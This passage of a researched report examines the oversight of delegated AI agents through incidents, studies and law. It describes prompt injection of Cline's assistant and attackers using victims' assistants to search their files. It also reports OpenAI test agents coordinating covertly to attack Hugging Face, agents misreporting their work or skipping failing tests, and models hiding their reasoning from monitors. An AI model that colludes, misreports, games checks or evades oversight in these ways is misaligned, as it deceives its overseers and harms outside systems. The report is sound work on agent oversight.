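The attackers' use of victims' AI assistants to search for files worked badly. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, found that about half of the victims had such an assistant. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Other attempts failed because of missing credentials or limits on which folders an assistant could search, and many of the searches that ran returned only harmless files belonging to Nx. The attackers rewrote their instructions during the attack, but a version that described the task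 as an authorised security test led to refusals.

### What the AI layers added

The Nx attack would have done nearly as much damage without any AI on the victims' machines. AI took data in fewer than a quarter of the cases that Wiz examined. The 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. If the two counts cover similar groups of victims, AI contributed less than about 5% of the secrets. Attackers later used stolen GitHub keys and a simple script to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

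These figures come from 2025. Today's assistants would search a computer much more competently, though they might also refuse more often. Developers would be unwise to count on assistants performing as poorly in future attacks as they did in this early one.

AI mattered more at Cline, because the attacker got in through the assistant. A form that only stored each issue for a person to read would not have run anyone's commands. Removing the assistant would probably have protected Cline, but it would not have stopped the attacker from looking for a different flaw in Cline or a different victim. Bargury found that the same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier, through a weakness that involved no AI.

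The Nx case shows that an ordinary script can let strangers run commands too, but a script can be fixed more reliably. A programmer can rewrite it to always treat a title as plain text, and a scanner can check for this. There is no equally reliable way to make a language model ignore instructions in something it has to read and understand. A newer model might have resisted Khan's test, which used Claude Opus 4.5, but Cline would still have been relying on it to resist every attempt. Cline eventually removed the assistant and limited any successor to reading, with no power to run commands. That limit makes an assistant less useful but protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

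Bargury described the case as an agent compromised by an agent to deploy an agent. That describes the software well but overstates the role of AI in the attack. Of the three agents, the attack depended only on Claude's behaviour. Cline's program was the package that carried the extra line, and there is no evidence that anybody used OpenClaw after it was installed. Stealing the key and publishing the package were ordinary steps that attackers had used before. The nesting of agents made it easier for the attacker to get in, but most of the damage the attack could have caused depended on keys with too many permissions.

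### Agents that built their own chain

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set up their own chain of delegation during a test of their hacking abilities in which they were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. The incident is much better evidence of weak isolation than of a danger in nesting. The agents met through a shared service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that other agents had left messages there since May, and that staff investigated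 an alert in June but decided the test did not need to stop. Proper isolation would have prevented the collaboration however many layers of AI were involved, but the agents would still have been willing to attack outside systems. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. Nesting made oversight harder mainly afterwards, when there was so much to read that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

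## What developers understand of code they delegate

In 2026, several groups tested whether people understand less of a system when AI builds it. The concern predates language models. In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more reliable a machine becomes, the less practice its operators get, although they must still step in when it fails. At the returns shop, an employee who answered customers' emails every day would be familiar with late parcels and missing labels. A manager who looks at the chatbot's work only after a complaint has to judge unusual cases with little experience.

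### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi applied Bainbridge's argument to agents in August 2026. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, logs and code faster than anyone can follow, so users stop checking closely and, with less practice, get worse at it.

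The paper has no data of its own. The studies it cites measured narrower effects, such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and a tendency to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong. Some of the cited studies examine how skills fade with sustained use of automation, but the evidence about coding agents is mostly interviews and developers' own accounts. The idea that people who oversee agents will lose their skills in the same way is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

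Much of the evidence concerns people who stopped doing a task themselves, although the slogan names oversight as the cause. If skills fade for lack of practice, regular work without AI should preserve them. If long sessions of approving an agent's actions wear people out, breaks and shorter shifts would help more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both approaches.

They call the second problem approval fatigue. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and a user who clicks "yes" all day may stop reading the requests. This is very plausible, but the paper relies on existing accounts of it rather than an experiment with agents' users. The closest field evidence is probably Yu and colleagues' finding that individual code reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Even there, fatigue may not be the cause, since the code may have improved or the reviewers may have learned which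 authors to trust.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. This would distinguish fatigue from well-earned trust, but it would take many errors. If a developer catches 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 36% to 81%, so a company could easily miss a gradual decline.

The most speculative part of the paper describes a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent will learn to write confident, simplified summaries, even if nobody intends this. The paper presents the loop as a possibility and doesn't document a case.

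### Learning with an AI assistant

The best-known experiment on programmers' skills came out of Anthropic's fellows programme. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

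The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them on their own. It is mildly reassuring that reading suffered least, because reviewers mostly read, but reviewers who can follow code also need to recognize when it is wrong to be much of a safeguard.

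Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but according to the paper, 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. So the result doesn't apply only to novice programmers, although all the participants were new to Trio.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

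| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
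| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people, the top three rows average 69%, about the same as working without AI, and the bottom three average 33%. But people chose their own way of working, and someone who asks good questions might have scored well in either group, so these averages don't show that asking questions cancels the harm. The groups are also tiny, and the best result comes from only two people.

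Judging by the trial runs, it could be hard to make developers practise without AI. In the first run, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the next, about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. The review also cites a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI harmed later unaided work, mainly among participants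 who asked for solutions instead of hints. Delegation seems to explain the losses better than AI use as such, though here too people chose how to use the AI.

### How well people know code they asked for

An overseer needs to know the particular program, which is different from knowing a library. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this knowledge in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a minus in place of a plus, and asked the participants, who had not known about this task in advance, to find them.

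| | Own code | Code made with the chatbot | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to a search of the code, so a developer would have to search the code some 20 times to lose the time saved. More seriously, people missed 20% of the errors in chatbot code, compared with 11.5% in their own.

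Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Those who copied more of the chatbot's code, or pasted the task description instead of writing their own prompt, took longer to find each error.

Before the search, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the chatbot's program the same as their understanding of the other one. They ran the programs and the tests about equally often in both cases, so they didn't make up for understanding the chatbot's code less well by testing it more. One participant said "That's a problem for my future self" about submitting code as soon as it passed the tests.

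The chatbot was a fairly small open model with its reasoning switched off, and it consistently failed one of the tasks on its first attempt. Several people said making mistakes in the first phase had taught them where to look for errors. Users of a stronger model would have less to repair and so might learn less, though Oertel and colleagues note that its code might also be closer to what developers expect, and so easier to follow.

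Developers write even less of the code themselves when they use agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built better pages in less time but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and did.

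The students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent for their first version did slightly better, despite understanding their code less, because they started with better code. Those who had used the chatbot from the start did better only when Balepur and colleagues compared people whose first versions were equally good. This complicates the premise that people can't manage what they don't understand, at least for small additions to a small program.

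Reviewing the agent's edits helped somewhat. Seven people who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through by typing the next prompt. The careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, however, and still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading code apparently did not fully substitute for writing it. The agent's users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent.

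Participants in all of these experiments lost their best source of help before they were tested on what they knew. This is a fair test of what people know on their own, but a developer at work who doesn't understand a function can ask an AI to explain it. Developers might perform much better with that help, provided the explanation is correct.

### Experienced developers and their shortcuts

Experiments on small tasks reveal little about how professionals supervise agents in large codebases. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

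Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They set limits on what it could touch, planned with it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work. When an agent went wrong partway through, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

Reviewing the agent's code was the hardest part. One developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to do it. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know exactly what the code did. Others were happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

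Developers took shortcuts to cope with the volume. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and assumed that an agent had followed its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that oversight is deteriorating. But the interviews took place only once, so they can't show a decline, and developers took shortcuts when reviewing one another's code long before agents existed. Passi is an author of both papers, so the position paper doesn't independently confirm the interviews.

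There is better evidence that the shortcuts are risky. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 types. In 11.5% of the cases, the agent departed from the expected course of work, often an agreed plan. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done. In 1.9%, it satisfied a check without doing the job. For example, one agent was supposed to make failing tests pass and instead marked them to be skipped.

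These are shares of complaints, not of all agents' work, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often to expect such a failure. But they show that the assumptions about plans and tests both fail in practice.

Mittal and colleagues then had 73 experienced users rate examples of these failures. The types that users judged most serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 types). The study measured opinions and did not test whether anyone caught a failure. Participants may also have rated a failure as more serious partly because it seemed hard to notice.

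Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice and less serious than did users who only thought it could happen. They may have learned what to look for. But people can't report failures they never noticed, so the experienced group will tend to contain those who met the obvious cases. Memory is also unreliable, as only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure when asked at the start to recall one they had experienced. Developers' impressions of how well they supervise agents, whether confident or worried, are therefore weak evidence.

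### What expertise still contributes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude models read the transcripts and rated the user's expertise and the outcome.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
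|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| The same, in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if they have never used Python. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time by the strict measure, and everyone else succeeded 29% of the time. Most of the benefit of expertise came from basic competence, and deep mastery added little.

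This suggests that the shop's manager could contribute a lot without reading any code. A manager who knows that the 30 days run from delivery can tell the agent so, ask what happens when a parcel arrives late, and recognize a wrong answer.

The figures probably overstate the effect, though. Anthropic's ratings of expertise partly depended on what the user asked Claude to verify, and a session counted as a verified success only if it contained evidence such as passing tests. A person who asks for more tests will score higher on both expertise and verified success, even if the software is no better. The measure also covers only the session itself, and can't show whether the code worked a month later or whether the user could have explained it.

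### What happens after weeks or months

Overseers worry about developers gradually losing their understanding of the code they delegate. Programmers have started to call this loss cognitive debt, by analogy with the technical debt that hasty code creates. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), by Tavantzis and colleagues, reviewed 76 articles, posts and similar sources by practitioners, who reported software that was harder to maintain and teams that shared less knowledge of it. The practitioners described the problem but did not measure it, and the review calls for research on how the debt builds up over time.

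Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people twice, but only 48 hours apart. They gave 55 students three short programming problems and either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the problems (89% to 69%) but remembered less about them afterwards (41% to 53%). Two days later the memory scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had barely changed. An earlier study they cite found no significant effect on what beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

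Longer studies measure general programming skill, and a skilled programmer can still know nothing about a given codebase. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions.

It is hard to find studies that follow a team's understanding of one AI-written codebase for even a few months. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The closest evidence is anecdotal. For example, Lopopolo admitted to not noticing for three weeks that a colleague had replaced one of Codex's main tools.

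A good study of how well developers understand delegated code over time would compare teams that build similar products with and without agents. Every few months, it would plant errors in the code and have developers look for them, both alone and with AI. The results are hard to predict. People forget code they wrote themselves, so the advantage of having written it may shrink within months. But agents may keep rewriting a program after its developers last looked at it, which would make even accurate memories out of date. The study would be expensive, and the agents would have changed by the time it finished, but a company could run a cheaper version on its own code.

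### Whether somebody has to read the code

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that programmers can delegate typing but not understanding, because "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." An AI can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a human remains accountable and must be able to reason about the system when it fails. Ewerlöf allows four exceptions: personal tools, demonstrations of an idea, throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, and software meant to do harm. For other software, the effort put into understanding the code should depend on how much damage a failure could do and how quickly somebody would notice it.

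*The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) abandons Osmani's earlier advice that developers review every line that AI generates. Osmani argues that every change still needs some review, and a person who owns the decision to release it, but that AI can do much of the checking. How far a team can rely on AI for this depends on how much effort it takes to check code that nobody has read, and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani discloses helping to build an AI coding tool.

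The two are closer than their titles suggest, since both favor reading more of the code where a failure would be serious. They disagree about whether a person can properly own a decision about code they haven't read. Owning a decision gives a person a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them what is wrong with the code. Under the four conditions for effective oversight, an owner of the kind Osmani describes has causal power and the right intentions but may lack epistemic access. Good tests can provide some of that access, but the owner still has to know what the tests leave out, which the developers who treated passing tests as a guarantee apparently didn't consider.

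Ewerlöf's position has a different weakness, which is that people can read code without understanding it. The students who accepted an agent's edits file by file still knew their code less well than those who had written their own. Anthropic's session data also suggest that people can direct an agent successfully while leaving most of the technical choices to it. But Ewerlöf is mainly concerned with the cost of running and repairing software for years, and data that stop at the end of a session can't refute that concern.

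Osmani himself cites evidence that human review does more than find defects, which makes it harder to replace. Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013 and found that only 14% were about defects. In the rest, reviewers taught colleagues something, explained the context or suggested a better approach. An AI reviewer can take over the search for defects. Osmani reports that engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1% of their AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. But developers who don't read a review learn nothing about the codebase from it, even if it is accurate.

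Some programmers give a more relaxed answer, which is that nobody ever fully understood a large program anyway. For any one person this is clearly right, and the results from Oertel and colleagues show how little AI might change. Suppose ten developers each write a tenth of a program, and that each would find errors at the rates in that experiment. One developer searching the whole program would find

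0.1 × 88.5% + 0.9 × 66.9% = 69.1%

of the errors. If all ten had used the chatbot, the figure would be 68.2%, which is hardly different.

But a team can instead send each part to whoever wrote it, and it would then find 88.5% of the errors with hand-written code and 80% with chatbot code. If agents wrote everything and nobody read it, there would be no one to ask, and the team would find about 67%. These rates come from tiny programs that people had written the same day, so the rates for real teams will differ. The reply is still wrong about teams, because each part of a program could have somebody who understood it even if no single person understood the whole.

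## Records, laws and waiting periods for chains of AI delegation

When nobody on a team has read the code, a record of what the agents did may be the best way to trace a fault. Such records are hard to keep once agents hand work to other agents, and researchers have proposed better ones that show the links between running agents. Lawmakers have given AI companies some oversight duties, which mostly concern the relationship between a finished system and its users. Anthropic has begun to wait before it lets a new model help build the next, which slows the move from one model to its successor.

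### The agent at the end of the chain

When agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, A can often watch B but not C. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from February, gives several reasons. A's agreement is with B and gives A no right to inspect C's work. B's owner may not want clients to know which suppliers it uses. The three agents may also have different monitoring systems, or C may handle private data that it can't pass up the chain.

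The paper's main remedy is for B to check C's work and send A a cryptographically signed report of the result, along with B's own work. A then has to judge only B, including how well B checks others. An outside body could certify B's methods.

A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the report is right. If B misses 20% of C's faults, A and anyone further up will receive properly signed reports approving the work that contains them. Adding signatures doesn't lower that rate, because only B has checked C's work. B could miss even more if it runs on the same model as C.

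Tomašev and colleagues suggest several further rules:

- **Checkable parts.** An agent should keep dividing a task until somebody, or some program, can verify each part, and only then delegate it.
- **Narrower permissions.** When B hands on part of a task, it should pass on only the permissions which that part needs.
- **Liability up the chain.** A holds B responsible for everything B took on, and B seeks compensation from C. Agents put down a deposit that they lose if the work turns out to be bad.
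- **Firebreaks.** At certain points an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

Narrower permissions seem the most useful of these, because they limit the damage even if nobody notices a fault. But they restrict only the access that somebody deliberately grants. Cline's assistant had narrow permissions, and the attacker still reached the publishing keys through storage that two jobs happened to share.

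Dividing a task into checkable parts works well for code with clear tests. It works less well for the returns chatbot, because "treats customers fairly" can't be split into parts that a program can check, and the chatbot may still do the wrong thing when every part passes.

Liability gives B's owner a good reason to check C before delivering the work, but an equally good reason to keep quiet about a fault discovered afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation score whenever an error is found, even long after payment, but this helps only if someone other than B finds the error. The deposit would also have to come from a person or a company, since an agent has no money of its own to lose.

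Of the four rules, only the firebreak can bring a person back into the chain, but it is hard to decide how often to use it. If an agent divides a task among five others and each of those does the same, there are 5 + 25 = 30 handovers, and reviewing each for two minutes would take a person an hour. To avoid approval fatigue, Tomašev and colleagues propose interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame.

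All of this is a design for future systems, and it would take time and money to run. The paper predicts that agents competing on price and speed would have an incentive to skip expensive checks, and it calls for rules that make some checks compulsory, such as those on financial transactions.

### Which instruction an action belonged to

Signed reports describe results. To investigate a fault, somebody usually needs to know what each agent actually did and on whose behalf. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show that ordinary logs often can't provide this. (Both work at Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs.)

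An ordinary log records who did what, to which file, and when. Many systems also record a trace, which links an action to the one that triggered it. Neither records which instruction the action was meant to carry out.

Suppose the shop's manager gives agent A two jobs at the same time. Instruction 1 is to settle a complaint about a late parcel, and instruction 2 is to send a supplier a summary of last month's sales. Agent A passes part of each job to agent B. An ordinary log would contain only the first three columns of this table.

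| Time | Agent | Action | Instruction | Handed down from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | A | Reads the complaint | 1 | – |
| 9:02 | A | Reads the sales figures | 2 | – |
| 9:03 | B | Reads the delivery record | 1a | 1 |
| 9:04 | B | Reads the full customer list | 2a | 2 |
| 9:05 | A | Emails the customer | 1 | – |
| 9:06 | A | Emails a file to the supplier | 2 | – |

A week later the manager wants to know why an agent read the whole customer list. The last two columns of the log show that B read it for the sales summary. From the first three columns alone, the manager would probably have assumed that B read it to handle the complaint, since the complaint was about a customer and B had just looked up the delivery. Reading it for the summary is much more worrying, because the file that A then sent to the supplier may have contained customers' details. The log doesn't prove that it did, but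 it shows which file the manager needs to check.

Sorting the ordinary log in other ways doesn't help. Grouping by agent puts B's two actions together, although they served different instructions. Grouping by time puts all six together. If each instruction led to at least one action, there are

2⁶ − 2 = 62

ways to divide the six actions between the two instructions, and the log is consistent with all of them. Common sense rules out most of the 62, but not the one that would mislead the manager.

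Mishra and Sharad prove the general version. If a log contains at least two actions but doesn't record instructions, one can assign its actions to two instructions in more than one way without changing any entry, so the log can't determine which assignment is correct. Analysts may still be able to guess well, but even better software can't confirm a guess from the log alone.

Traces show what triggered an action, but that doesn't establish who authorised it. One instruction can set off many unconnected actions, such as parallel searches or a second attempt after a failure. A single trace can also include work done under several instructions.

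The proposed solution is a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and their tools and labels every action as it happens. The label identifies the instruction behind the action and the authenticated person or service that gave it. If one agent passes work to another, the new instruction carries a link to the old one, as in the last column of the table. The gateway also translates each tool's terms into a few common verbs (read, write, share and invoke), so an investigator can search email and file storage together. When an action arrives without an instruction, the gateway marks it as unknown.

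A session number would be easier to add, but an agent may start a new session when it retries a task or hands it to another agent. The investigator would again have to guess which sessions belonged together.

The labels can also help reviewers spot an agent going beyond its task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches the customer database, which is reasonable. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. Each action looks harmless in its own tool's log. A reviewer who sees them grouped under one instruction can tell that the agent moved to a new and more sensitive kind of data without anyone approving a wider task.

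### What the logging tests found

Mishra and Sharad simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and tried to work out from ordinary logs which actions belonged together. The agents read from several tools at once, handed tasks to other agents, and retried after failures.

Grouping actions by trace typically recovered only 6% of an instruction's actions in the first kind of work and 4% in the third. In those two kinds of work, a typical instruction was split into 35 or 55 unconnected pieces. The method did well when agents handed tasks to one another, but only because the simulation happened to give each instruction one unbroken trace.

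Methods that also used timing typically recovered all of an instruction's actions, but left between about 130 and more than 100,000 possible groupings. (The paper's text and results table differ on which method some of the figures belong to.) Full recovery alone doesn't make a method useful, because putting a whole day's log into one group would recover every action of every instruction without showing an investigator which actions came from which instruction.

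The gateway scored perfectly because it recorded the right answer for every action it saw. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this result holds "by construction". The experiment therefore measured how badly guesswork fails, but it did not test how well a gateway would work in a real company.

The overhead was small in a trial with real tool calls. Each log entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of actions. Questions that had taken six to 14 steps of searching and matching to answer took one to three.

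Coverage is likely to be a bigger problem than cost, because the gateway records only what passes through it. In the simulation, that was 80% of actions. If an instruction leads to 20 actions and each has an independent 80% chance of passing through, the chance of a complete record is

0.8²⁰ = 0.012,

or about 1%. Even at 95% coverage it is only 36%. A company would have to block the other routes, which is a job for isolation rather than logging. The OpenAI agents that organised an attack in July did so through a software installation service that nobody had meant them to use for messages.

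Labels don't show why an agent acted. If a prompt injection hijacks an agent, the gateway will file the agent's actions under the manager's instruction, because the agent was using the manager's authority. An investigator would then want to read the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this record is becoming less reliable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

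Nested tools are also hard to trace because a program may act months after an agent wrote it. When the returns chatbot refuses a refund, the log will link the refusal to that day's customer, not to the manager's request for a chatbot or to the agent that got the date rule wrong. Somebody would have to link the program's log to the history of its code. That seems feasible, since code repositories already record each change, but they often don't show which agent made it.

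### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

A company that uses a high-risk system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the supplier must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the user company, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the user company to carry out those specified measures. A supplier could therefore specify a good approval procedure that no customer follows.

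Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even then, Article 14 will rarely apply to AI that writes software. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the courts but not software development. If an agent writes a program that screens job applicants, the program will be high-risk and its supplier will have to make human oversight possible, but the agent probably won't be high-risk.

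Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could extend the high-risk category to more agents. They treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if the same documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An agent that can both write code and screen applicants might count as high-risk, but only because of the screening.

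Article 14 makes visible the last link in the chain, between a finished system and its overseer. It affects earlier links only indirectly, because a supplier that has to explain a program's limitations must first find them.

A 2026 change does more for the earlier links. When a company adapts an AI system for a high-risk purpose, it becomes legally responsible as the system's supplier, and the original supplier has to help by providing technical documentation, describing known ways the system fails, and giving access for tests. This resembles the right to find out about C that A lacks in the three-agent example. But the original supplier has no such duty if it clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses, and many suppliers will presumably say so.

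Separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models come closer to covering the models that write software. Twenty-four developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. They must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and test the model both on single questions and as part of an agent with tools. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the code lists evasion of human oversight as a source of risk but gives little practical guidance on overseeing an agent.

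### State laws and models that only staff use

Much of the nested tooling at OpenAI and Anthropic involves models the public can't yet use, so a law that applies only once a company releases a model would not cover that tooling until then.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fault that made test results unreliable would count only if it contributed materially to such a risk.

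OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to comply with the Californian and European rules, and shows how a company may interpret them. For risks from circumventing oversight, it applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models used internally. This leaves OpenAI some room to decide which internal models need the full process.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article published by The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Both laws resemble California's, so they probably cover internal use as well, but how far will depend on how regulators interpret them.

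The Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could matter more than another published framework. A state that receives only a company's summary is in much the same position as agent A when it reads B's report on work it can't inspect. An auditor could check whether the company's account matches what its models do, if the audit covers internal tools and examines more than paperwork.

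Developers may also have to pay for harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that a company that causes harm through lack of reasonable care should remain liable even if it complied with every safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives "do not line up". That seems right for the danger discussed here. A company can't compensate people for a loss of control over AI, and even in less extreme cases, an injured customer would struggle to prove which of several AI-built layers caused the harm.

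### Waiting before a model works on its successor

None of these laws sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to develop the next. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

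*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit of this kind among five principles for future legislation. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei presents it as a way to draw a line on a spectrum that runs from using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, as companies have done for years, to a point where a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without any person understanding the process. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), states the general aim of slowing progress enough for "risk prevention" to keep up.

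A wait costs a company less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, the time lost in a wait of *w* days is

*w*(1 − 1/*s*).

With a 14-day wait and a model that speeds up research by 20%, the company loses 14 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 2.3 days per generation. If the new model doubles the speed, the company loses seven days. The wait therefore slows development most when each model contributes a great deal to the next, which is also when people most need the time.

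Critics support the principle but think the waiting period is too short. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and has modelled the proposals. The table gives the group's median estimates of how long each waiting period would delay two milestones.

| Wait before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
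|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

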